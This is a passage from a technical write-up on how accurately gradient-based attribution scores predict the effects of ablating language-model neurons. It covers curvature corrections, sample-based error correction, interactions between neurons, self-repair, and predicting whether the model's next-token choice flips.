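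### Finding unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

reliability score = size of the curvature term / size of the first-order estimate

A high reliability score means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the name. In the two-token example, the score is 0.22/0.09, or about 2.5. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names had an effect of 0.77, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.3. Adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

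Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could identify bad estimates, meaning those with a relative error above 50%, on 3,600 heads and neuron inputs in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. This caught 89% of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those below the threshold. A low score is therefore good evidence that an estimate is roughly right, while a high score is mainly a reason to check it.

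Like a single correction, the score can fail when F is almost flat at the original activation but bends sharply farther away, because the gradient and curvature at the original activation can both be small. The score is also undefined when the first-order estimate is zero.

For a single neuron, measuring the real effect takes less computation than calculating either the score or the correction. When Zhang and colleagues timed both operations on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took 0.13 seconds, as long as about 15 exact measurements run in batches. A midpoint gradient has a similar drawback because it requires a separate run with the neuron at half its activation.

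Using one Hessian-vector product to correct every neuron's prediction at once would be much faster, but it would mix each neuron's own curvature with its interactions with other neurons. For example, if F = a₁ · a₂ and the activations are 2 and 3, this correction would change each neuron's predicted drop from 6, which is correct, to 3.

Random signs can in principle separate a component's own curvature from its interactions with other components. Multiplying the Hessian by a random list of +1s and −1s, then multiplying each entry of the result by the sign at the same position in the list, gives each component's own curvature plus interaction terms that average out over many repetitions. But with all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B included, the typical interaction noise was 77 times the component's own curvature. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so even reducing it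 to the size of the typical curvature would take about 6,000 repetitions, which is far slower than measuring all 1,152 heads exactly.

### Correcting with a few exact measurements

GUIDED-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses exact measurements of some neurons to correct the estimates for others. It relies on the fact that many neurons' errors on one prompt have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign in about half of the cases. For one prompt and one layer, the method has five steps:

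1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Measure these 64 neurons exactly and find the median of the errors, measured effect minus estimate.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimates of all the neurons not measured.

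Suppose the errors of five sampled neurons are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50. The median is 0.02, and adding it to an estimate of 0.10 for an unmeasured neuron gives 0.12. The mean is 0.116, mostly because of the 0.50 error, and adding it instead would more than double the estimate, to 0.216. Zhang and colleagues found that the median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

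They compared GUIDED-AP with spending the same time measuring the neurons with the largest estimates and leaving the other estimates unchanged. F was a logit difference. The table shows how much lower the mean absolute error was with GUIDED-AP.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Two people | Facts | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
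| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% | 18% | 14% |

These gains are consistent, but the errors were already small. Uncorrected estimates for Gemma's neurons had a relative error of 1.4% to 1.8%. The next table compares several methods on 30 prompts per task and lists their running times per prompt and layer. The two derivative methods correct only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Error, two people | Seconds | Error, subject-verb agreement | Seconds |
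|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Measuring the largest | 1.29% | 2.6 | 0.91% | 1.7 |
| One second-order correction | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.03% | 18.8 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31% | 147 | 0.92% | 146 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 0.72% | 1.6 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0% | 125 | 0% | 69 |

Integrated gradients on 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. Four points gave the same error as eight. Integrated gradients had therefore probably converged for those neurons, and the remaining error probably came from the thousands of neurons left uncorrected. A single second-order correction removed nearly as much error as integrated gradients. This suggests curvature explains most of the error for neurons with large estimates, even though correcting for curvature barely changed the median error for activations in Pythia.

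The shift makes little difference to which neurons look important, because it moves all the unmeasured estimates by the same amount. Both GUIDED-AP and measuring the largest found the top ten almost perfectly. The shift matters more when estimates are added up. If 10,000 estimates are each 0.0001 too low, their total is too low by 1, whereas independent errors of that size would mostly cancel.

Rounding may cause part of the shared error. Every measured effect is the difference in F between an altered run and the same untouched run, so a rounding error in the untouched run's F shifts all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues checked GUIDED-AP's estimates against values of F recomputed with 64-bit precision in the final step, the gain fell from 17% to 10% for Gemma on sentences about two people, and from 11% to 4% for Qwen3-14B on verbs.

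The correction can increase the error if it is based on an unrepresentative sample. Zhang and colleagues tried using the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, whose errors tend to differ from those of typical neurons. This shift raised the error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on Gemma for sentences about two people.

They also tried to reuse errors across prompts, for attention heads only. They measured heads on 50 prompts, averaged each head's errors, and added that average to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On facts, this reduced the error of the average estimates by 75% to 79%. On sentences about two people, it raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured each head on prompts where its estimate was large, so its errors there may not have represented its errors on other prompts.

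### How far the linear range extends

We can change a neuron's activation gradually and see where the response stops being linear, instead of comparing a prediction with one ablation. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, did this in seven models, from BERT to Llama2-70B. They shifted activations by up to 10 in either direction in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual question.

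Zhao and colleagues call a neuron linear if the correlation between shift and probability is at least 0.95 in absolute value for shifts of up to 2. In six of the models, 92% to 97% of randomly chosen neurons were linear, but in Qwen2.5-7B only 65% were. Correlations weakened as the range of shifts grew, but remained high.

A correlation of 0.95 still allows large errors at the ends of the range. Suppose a shift of s in a neuron's activation changes F by s + 0.3s². For shifts between −2 and 2, the correlation is about 0.95, so the neuron would barely count as linear. If its activation is 2, zeroing it is a shift of −2. The gradient predicts that F will drop by 2, but it actually drops by 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The percentages therefore show that most responses are roughly straight over this range, but they don't show whether most predicted drops are accurate. Random neurons also tend to have small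 effects, and the neurons researchers want to ablate may be less linear.

To estimate the slope of the line without running all these interventions, Zhao and colleagues proposed NeurGrad:

NeurGrad = gradient · sign of the activation

They added the sign because ordinary gradients matched the measured slopes well in size (a correlation of 0.96) but not in direction (−0.43). This mismatch is puzzling because the gradient and the slope must agree in both for a small enough change. It could have arisen because a positive shift in their experiment moved activations away from zero, which would lower negative activations instead of raising them.

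A prediction for zero ablation should not include NeurGrad's sign factor. If the activation is −2 and the gradient is 0.5, the predicted drop is −1. Replacing the gradient with NeurGrad would give +1, which has the wrong sign.

NeurGrad's correlation with the measured slopes ranged from 0.59 in the Qwen model to 1.00 in Llama2-70B. For integrated gradients, the correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.74 in the six models where Zhao and colleagues ran them, and each run on Llama2-7B took 19 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for NeurGrad. Integrated gradients are not meant to match the slope around the original activation, so these correlations do not show that they are worse at predicting ablations.

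### When to trust, correct or measure

**Measuring** the effect of ablating each neuron is the better choice when the list of neurons is short. The times for Gemma-2-9B work out to between 4 and 9 milliseconds per neuron and prompt, so testing 100 neurons on 100 prompts would take about 40 to 90 seconds. Exact measurement is also better for any neuron whose individual effect matters to a conclusion, especially if its activation is unusually large or F is a probability close to 0 or 1.

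It is reasonable to rely on the estimates when there are too many neurons to measure and a representative sample has small errors. A sample of 64 neurons spread across the range of scores is a reasonable start, since larger samples did not consistently improve GUIDED-AP. The gradient should be with respect to the activation, and F should be a logit difference if possible. How small the errors need to be depends on the purpose. Uncorrected estimates were good enough for a target of 2% relative error in seven of the nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested, but for a target of 0.5% in none of them.

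Correcting the estimates is useful when the sample's errors mostly share a sign and are large enough to matter. The correction shifts each estimate by the median error, and it should be tested on a few more neurons before it is applied to the rest. If the errors are large but have mixed signs, shifting every estimate by the same amount won't help. It is then best to spend the remaining time measuring the neurons with the largest estimates, and to treat the other scores only as a rough ranking.

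## Predicting the effect of removing many neurons at once

A neuron's effect can depend on which other neurons are still active. Adding scores doesn't account for this, so the sum can poorly predict the effect of removing a group of neurons even if each score is exactly right for removing that neuron alone.

### Cross terms

Let D(1) be the measured drop from ablating neuron 1 alone, and D(1, 2) the drop from ablating neurons 1 and 2 together. Their interaction is the part of the joint drop that the single drops leave unexplained:

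interaction = D(1, 2) − D(1) − D(2)

The two effects are additive if the interaction is zero. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) calculates it for pairs of one attention head and one MLP in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and finds values that are too large to neglect. Three neurons can also interact in ways that no two of them do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, write the exact effect of removing any group as a sum over all its subsets. For a measured drop, this gives

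group drop = sum of single drops + sum of pair interactions + sum of three-way interactions + …

A prediction made by adding scores estimates the first sum and omits the rest. If F is smooth, a second-order Taylor expansion shows where the largest omitted terms usually come from:

group drop ≈ sum of aᵢ · Fᵢ − ½ · sum of aᵢ² · Fᵢᵢ − sum over pairs of aᵢ · aⱼ · Fᵢⱼ

Fᵢ is the gradient for neuron i, and Fᵢᵢ is the neuron's curvature, which the previous section covered. Fᵢⱼ is how much neuron i's gradient changes per unit increase in neuron j's activation, and the terms that contain it are the cross terms. In the earlier example F = a₁ · a₂, with activations of 2 and 3, F₁₂ is 1 and the cross term is −6. Adding it to the summed prediction of 12 gives the true drop of 6.

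Interactions between neurons matter more in larger groups because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Suppose that removing each neuron alone causes a drop of 0.1, and that each pair's interaction is 0.001 in size. If all the interactions are positive, 50 neurons have single drops that add up to 5, and their 1,225 pairs add another 1.2. With 200 neurons, the single drops add up to 20 and the 19,900 interactions add about 20 more, so summing the single drops predicts only about half the true drop. If the interactions have random signs, though, their total for 200 neurons is typically only about 0.14 in size. How well the sum predicts the effect of removing a large group therefore depends less on the size of a typical interaction than on whether most interactions share a sign.

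### Redundant neurons

Redundancy can hide the effect of a whole group. Suppose F = min(3, a₁ + a₂) and both activations are 3. Their sum is 6, well above the ceiling of 3, so a small change in either activation doesn't affect F.

| Neurons set to zero | F | Measured drop | Sum of gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The gradient scores are already exact for each neuron alone, so better single-neuron estimates would not help. Integrated gradients would give each neuron a score of 1.5. As with F = a₁ · a₂, these scores would correctly predict the effect of removing both neurons, but not of removing either one alone. This could happen with two neurons in the same layer if a later component saturates when it receives their combined output.

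In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) computed gradient scores for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, linked neurons that often scored highly together, and divided the resulting network into thousands of small groups called communities. One community, six neurons in six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six caused a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original output distribution, while zeroing six random neurons barely changed most predictions.

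The researchers then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. For this test they also zeroed nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers.

| Community neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons adds at most about 0.01 to the divergence, so the single effects sum to no more than 0.06, but removing all six together adds 4.50. Some of this gap arises because divergence grows with the square of small changes. Six equal shifts in the same direction would cause 36 times the divergence of one, which is only 0.36. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects real redundancy. For example, keeping only the layer 14 neuron lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, yet removing only that neuron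 has almost no effect.

Some communities are not redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. It is unclear how common either pattern is, because the communities account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts.

### Self-repair

Later layers can compensate for a removal, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer made another layer compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this to individual attention heads in several models and finds that the compensation is imperfect and noisy. Part of the compensation comes from a small number of MLP neurons that erase what earlier components have written, because they have less to erase when an earlier component is removed.

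Compensation affects a prediction differently depending on whether it is active before the ablation. Suppose neuron U has an activation of 2 and a direct weight of 1, and neuron V is in a later layer. V could be a counterweight that subtracts 0.6 from F for each unit of U's activation. Or V could be a dormant backup, which contributes nothing while U is active but adds 1.2 to F when U is zero.

| V's role | Direct score of U | Gradient score of U | Drop without U | Drop without V | Drop without both |
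|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Dormant backup | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |

Removing U lowers F by 0.8 in both cases. The gradient score predicts this drop if V is a counterweight, because V already responds to small changes in U, but not if V is a dormant backup. The interaction between U and V is 1.2 in both cases, so adding the drops measured when removing each alone gives the wrong prediction for removing both.

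Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from counterweights. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They moved these core neurons in steps from their activations on a true statement to their activations on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the answer at each step. The contributions of 68 components depended reliably on the core neurons; 52 of these components opposed the core neurons and 16 reinforced them. Straight lines fitted at three steps explained 65% to 91% of the variation at steps left out of the fit.

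This is encouraging for gradient scores, because a gradient includes compensation that is linear and already active. But the evidence covers only activations between the core neurons' values on the two statements, and zero can be far outside that range, as it was in Yavuz's study of capital cities. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response flattened when they pushed the core neurons well past their values on the opposite statement. They also found that core neurons interact. In models with two core neurons, changing both by a small amount moved the later components more than the two separate changes combined. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose the components partly for promoting or suppressing words about truth, so other kinds of compensation may be less regular.

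### Finding dormant backups

In GPT-2 small, some backup attention heads do become more active after other heads are removed. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, three heads copy the correct name to the output. Gong and colleagues found that ablating all three lowers the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads make up for much of the loss. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

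Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the untouched model. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. Any score that uses only this information must then treat them alike. Their method, conditional co-ablation, compares two measurements for each candidate:

1. Ablate the candidate in the untouched model and measure the effect.
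2. Ablate the main components, then ablate the candidate too and measure the additional effect.
3. Rank candidates by how much their effect grew.

Ablating the main components changes a candidate's effect on the logits by the sum of all its interactions with them, including interactions among three or more components. Measuring this change takes two forward passes per candidate, plus two that all candidates share. In the redundancy example, neuron 2 has no effect in the untouched model but an effect of 3 once neuron 1 is ablated.

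In GPT-2, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the untouched model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just picking out heads that matter whenever the model is damaged. The results were weaker outside this well-studied case. In 12 tests on other prompts and groups of heads, the rank correlation between the method's scores and measured repair was positive in 11, but it averaged only 0.12.

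A variant that uses gradients may be more useful for making predictions about neurons. Gong and colleagues computed AtP* scores before and after removing the main heads and ranked candidates by the change, which also gave 94%. This takes only a few extra passes for all candidates together, whereas measuring every neuron twice would take hundreds of thousands. But they tested only heads, so the neurons with the largest increases are still candidates to check by ablation.

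### A test with up to 1,000 neurons

Liu and colleagues tested summed direct scores on groups of 50 to 1,000 neurons, with declining requests as the behavior. They measured the output as the projection d · h before the final normalization. They separately measured the drop in the logit gap, which is the difference between the logits of two sets of tokens. They report changes, such as −38.5 and −37.9 for 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, so the table reverses the signs to show drops.

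| Model | Neurons | Predicted drop | Measured drop | Measured ÷ predicted | Relative error | Drop in logit gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 38.5 | 37.9 | 0.98 | 3.7% | 49% | 12 of 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 200 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 1.06 | 6.7% | 56% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,000 | 61.4 | 66.1 | 1.08 | 8.6% | 120% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | – | – | 1.11 | – | 47% | 5 of 12 |
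| Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | – | – | 1.22 | – | 66% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,000 | – | – | 1.37 | – | 83% | 12 of 12 |

For 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, the correlation between predicted and measured drops was 0.97 across 16 prompts. The prediction error was 3.7%, whereas guessing the average measured drop for every prompt would have given an error of about 15%, judging by how much the drops varied. Removing random neurons from the same layers had little effect, even in groups of 1,000.

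The result is less impressive as a test of additivity. The direct prediction of d · h is true by arithmetic for neurons in the last layer. The 50 neurons are all in the last seven of the model's 36 layers, so at most six later layers could cause an error. The test shows that those few layers hardly changed the total, but we can't assume that this holds for neurons in the first half of the network. Reporting the error separately for each layer, and leaving out the last layer, would make the test more informative.

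The prediction is also less accurate for the neurons added later than for the whole group, where the error is only 8.6%. Going from 50 neurons to 1,000 raises the predicted drop by 22.9 and the measured drop by 28.2, so the additional 950 neurons have an effect 23% larger than predicted.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the predictions were too small at every group size, and the shortfall grew from 11% to 37% of the predicted drop. Liu and colleagues attribute this to higher-order terms. Another possible cause is that direct scores omit all effects through later layers, including linear ones. Summing gradient scores for the same neurons would help distinguish the two explanations. If the gradient sums matched the measured drops, the missing effects would be mostly linear.

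### From the projection to the logit gap

Predicting the projection accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of the logit gap, because the drops in the two aren't proportional. When the number of ablated neurons in Qwen3-4B increased from 50 to 200, the drop in the projection grew by 50%, but the drop in the logit gap grew by only 14%. From 200 to 1,000 neurons, the drop in the projection grew by another 16%, while the drop in the logit gap more than doubled.

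One reason is that removing many neurons changes the size of h and therefore the normalization divisor. Another is that the projection averages over each set of tokens, while the gap in this experiment uses the highest logit in each set, and an ablation can change which token that is. A better way to predict the gap would be to predict each token's logit separately, estimate the new divisor and then take the highest logit in each set.

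Removing 50 neurons lowered the gap by almost the same percentage in both models, but changed 12 of 14 answers in Qwen and only 5 of 12 in Llama. Removing 1,000 neurons also degraded about half of Llama's generated text, so some of the answer changes at that level probably reflect general damage to the model.

### Checking additivity with pairs

Liu and colleagues also measured interactions directly. They took the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models, which form 105 pairs per model, and divided the size of each pair's interaction by the size of its joint drop.

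| Model | Average effect of one neuron | Interaction, same layer | Interaction, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 6.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 91% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 148% | 74% |

In the last two models, the effects of single neurons were smaller than the noise, so the percentages can't be used to judge additivity. The test gives usable results for the other two models, though the figures for one of them, Qwen3-4B, include only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5.

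Neurons in the same layer compute their activations from the same input, so ablating one leaves the others unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that their effects must be exactly additive, but later layers can still make the effects interact. In the redundancy example, neither neuron affects the other's activation, yet their effects are far from additive. Seven of the 15 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are in its last layer, where there is no later layer to create an interaction, so the low figure for same-layer pairs may be weak evidence about pairs in earlier layers.

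Small interactions between pairs of neurons also leave a lot of uncertainty about the effect of removing a group. Suppose 50 neurons have equal effects, and every pair's interaction is 2.2% of its joint drop, the average that Liu and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B. The interactions typically change the group's drop by about 3% if their signs are random, but by 108% if they all have the same sign. A useful report therefore has to include the signs of the interactions as well as their sizes.

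A second test kept the signs of the interactions. For 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B and 184 in Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers summed the interactions on each prompt and checked whether the total correlated with the shortfall of the single-neuron effects. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.20, and the researchers concluded that the interactions are mostly noise. But with only 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6.

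Splitting a group in half is a more direct check. It takes three ablations, one for each half and one for the whole group, and captures every interaction between the halves, including those among many neurons. Liu and colleagues split their neurons into the 22 with positive direct weights and the 28 with negative ones. The joint drop was within 12.6% of the sum of the two separate drops. This deviation is much larger than the pair test suggests, though they describe the result as confirming additivity. Repeating the check with several random splits would show whether 12.6% is typical.

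### When single effects are too small to add

Noise can make a sum of measured effects look like a much worse predictor than it is. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons in a small reasoning model and measured the change in the model's loss on its reasoning text. The loss rose for 45 of the groups, but the effects of ablating the same neurons one at a time added up to a decrease for all 50, so the sum had the wrong sign for 90% of them. Mishra concludes that individual effects cancel instead of adding up.

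Another explanation is a rounding error in the untouched run, which shifts every measured effect by the same amount. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change caused by a disturbance the size of a rounding error. If the shared error made every effect 0.00002 too low, the sum of 100 effects would be 0.002 too low, while the measured effect of ablating all 100 neurons at once would be only 0.00002 too low. This would explain why all 50 sums were negative, which we wouldn't expect if the errors were independent.

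Mishra's results still support measuring the effects of groups of neurons instead of adding up the tiny effects of single neurons. Mishra computed the effects separately on two halves of the data and compared the resulting rankings. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100.

### High-ranking neurons with no effect

Liu and colleagues applied their ranking to eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B and ablated the top 50 neurons for each. The ablation had a large effect on two, declining requests and correcting a user's false statement. It had no effect on the other six:

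- choosing between English and Chinese
- recalling facts
- starting a chain of reasoning
- detecting math problems
- using tools
- writing code

Their explanation is that the neurons for these six behaviors responded strongly to the change in the prompt but had low direct weights. Even the 50 highest-ranked neurons can all have small scores.

The sum of c · a would probably have predicted most of these failures. For four of the six behaviors, all 50 neurons are in the last two layers, where the direct prediction of the projection has to be nearly exact. If ablating them left the projection unchanged, their c · a values must have added up to about zero, either because they were all small or because positive and negative values canceled. The paper doesn't report these sums, and some of its checks measured changes in the model's answers instead of the logits. In one, ablating 200 neurons for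 factual recall changed at most 1 of 16 answers, which could happen even if the logits changed a lot.

Liu and colleagues propose a different warning sign, the ratio between the last MLP's contribution to F and the contribution already in the residual stream. Across 13 models, this ratio explained 81% of the variation in how much ablation affected the refusal of requests. Both the ratio and the sum of c · a take one forward pass to compute, but the ratio is the same for every set of neurons in a model, so the sum is the better guide to a particular ablation.

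Ranking by contrast score may also explain an uneven result on 200 new prompts. Removing the top 10 neurons lowered the logit gap by 1.8%, while removing the top 20 lowered it by 39.7%. The first ten could be redundant with the next ten, or their c · a values could be small or partly cancel. Adding up c · a for both sets would distinguish these explanations. In another experiment in the paper, removing the top 10 neurons lowered the gap by 56%, so the result may depend heavily on the prompts or on which neurons the ranking selects.

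### Learning scores from joint removals

Some methods fit their scores to runs in which many components are ablated at once. Shah and colleagues fitted COAR to thousands of random ablations, and Yavuz fitted scores to all subsets of 12 neurons. Both sets of scores are in units of F and can be added.

Matryoshka attribution also learns from joint removals, but its scores can't be added into a predicted drop. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, start by giving every component a score of zero. Each training step then has four parts:

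1. Pick a random number k between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Give each component a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for higher scores, so that the weights add up to k.
3. Blend each component's value with its value from another prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the original value and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores to improve it.

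Because k varies, the method produces a single ranking that should work for groups of any size. It is closely related to the gradient scores described earlier, because its first update is the difference in activation times the gradient, measured in the partly replaced model and with the average subtracted. This update, averaged over many values of k, matches a version of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores adapt to interactions that neither gradient scores nor integrated gradients can learn from.

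Matryoshka attribution has the highest average score on a public benchmark for locating circuits, at 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. The benchmark measures how much of the logit difference remains when only the highest-ranked components are kept. In a separate comparison on single neurons, the method also kept more of the logit difference than the alternatives, after 5,000 training steps per task.

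This procedure depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, because the weights must still add up to k. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 are therefore equivalent to scores of 102, 101 and 100, even though the two highest scores add up to 3 in the first case and 203 in the second.

The training goal also rewards finding components that are enough to preserve the answer, rather than predicting what happens without them. When two neurons are redundant, keeping either one is enough, so the second can rank low even though removing both would change the answer. The ranking is useful for choosing a small group to keep, but learning how far F falls when that group is removed still requires running the ablation or using scores in units of F.

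## Predicting whether the model's answer changes

A drop of 2 in the margin changes the model's answer if the original margin was 1, but not if it was 5. To predict whether the answer changes, we need the original margin as well as the predicted drop. We get the original margin from the same forward pass that gives us the activations.

### The rule for greedy decoding

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. For each competing token j, let mⱼ be the margin on the untouched run, and let Dⱼ be the drop in that margin when we ablate the neurons. The ablated run then has a margin of mⱼ − Dⱼ. Token j overtakes the chosen token when this number is negative, so the next token changes if

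Dⱼ > mⱼ for at least one competitor j

We predict whether the answer changes by replacing Dⱼ in the rule with the sum of the signed scores, computed with the margin over j as the output measure. If several competitors overtake the chosen token, the new token is the one with the largest Dⱼ − mⱼ.

Checking only the runner-up can miss a flip. In this invented example, a third token wins.

| Token | Logit before | Predicted logit after | Margin before | Predicted drop in margin |
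|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scar | 10 | 9 | – | – |
| Simba | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Mufasa | 6 | 9.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

"Scar" stays ahead of "Simba", but a third token, "Mufasa", overtakes it. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 copies altered by compression or noise. As the copies diverged further from the originals, flips to a third token increased faster than swaps between the top two.

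*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves that the greedy token cannot change if its margin over the runner-up exceeds the range of the logit changes (the largest change minus the smallest). The changes in the table are −1, +1 and +3.5, so the range is 4.5. If the other tokens' logit changes also lie between −1 and +3.5, any token that starts more than 4.5 below "Scar" cannot win, so we can ignore it.

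Direct scores make it easy to check the whole vocabulary. We add up a · w over the ablated neurons and multiply the sum by the final matrix, including the rescaling. With gradient scores, we can in practice check only the tokens with the highest logits, because of the extra backward passes. Forward-mode differentiation estimates the changes in all logits at once for one fixed group of neurons, but running the ablation on that group takes less computation and is exact.

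### Why errors matter most near the threshold

Suppose the margin is 3.0 and the predicted drop is 3.4, so the rule predicts a flip. If the predictions have a slope of 0.8, the real drop should be about 0.8 · 3.4 = 2.7, and the answer should not change. At this slope, we should expect a flip only if the predicted drop exceeds 3.0/0.8 = 3.75.

Individual drops also scatter around the values the slope predicts. If these remaining errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, we can calculate the chance that the model's answer changes for each predicted drop.

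| Predicted drop | After multiplying by 0.8 | Flip according to the uncorrected rule? | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | No | 0.3% |
| 3.4 | 2.7 | Yes | 29% |
| 4.0 | 3.2 | Yes | 66% |
| 6.0 | 4.8 | Yes | Over 99.9% |

The same errors hardly affect the forecasts for drops of 2.0 and 6.0, but they make the forecasts for the two drops in between uncertain. Reporting these chances is more informative than reporting a plain yes or no.

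The slope can be much further from 1 than in this example. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the MLP neurons and attention coordinates that contributed most to the predicted token's logit in a model built like GPT-2 small. The logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct scores. Oskin attributes the shortfall to compensation by the remaining components. The margin may have fallen by a different proportion. In Liu and colleagues' refusal experiments, the predictions were close for Qwen3-4B but too small for Llama-3.2-3B. A slope from one model, type of score or group size may therefore give the wrong threshold for another.

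When the margin is tiny, rounding alone can change the answer. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 school math problems in two 16-bit number formats. The generated text differed on 59 problems. At the step where the texts diverged, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the top two tokens were exactly tied. In matched cases where the texts agreed, the median margin was 5.9. A test of flip predictions should therefore report near-ties separately, because rounding may flip them rather than ablation.

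Felicio gives a formula for how often small disturbances flip a token:

flip rate ≈ ½ · density of margins near zero · average size of the shift in margin

If 2% of prompts have margins between 0 and 0.1 logits, the density is 0.2 per logit. A disturbance that shifts margins by 0.1 on average, up as often as down, then flips about 1% of the answers, because only downward shifts can flip an answer. Ablating neurons that support the answer lowers nearly every margin, so the rate is closer to 2%.

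### Greedy decoding versus sampling

Many applications sample the next token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Sampling has no threshold, so every change in the margin changes the chance of a different answer. With only two tokens,

competitor's probability = 1/(1 + e^(margin/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random when it is higher. The table uses a temperature of 1.

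| Margin before | Margin after | Greedy token | Competitor's chance before | Competitor's chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.5 | Unchanged | 5% | 38% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | Changes | 45% | 55% |

The ablation in the first row makes a large difference to users who sample, although it doesn't flip the greedy answer. The ablation in the second row flips the greedy answer with only a small change in probability.

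*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* also proves that the total probability that moves between tokens is at most tanh(range/4T), where the range is again that of the logit changes. For a range of 2.5 and a temperature of 1, the limit is 55 percentage points. A fall in the margin from 1.25 to −1.25 moves the full 55 points, while the fall from 3.0 to 0.5 moves 33.

For sampled text, it therefore makes more sense to predict a probability than a changed answer. Testing that prediction takes many samples per prompt, because a single different answer could have occurred without the ablation.

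### Scoring flip predictions

Suppose an ablation changes the model's answer on 40 of 200 held-out prompts, and the signed scores predicted a change on 50. The table groups these invented results by the margin before ablation.

| Original margin | Prompts | Predicted flips | Measured flips | Correctly predicted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 40 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| 1 to 3 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
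| Above 3 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

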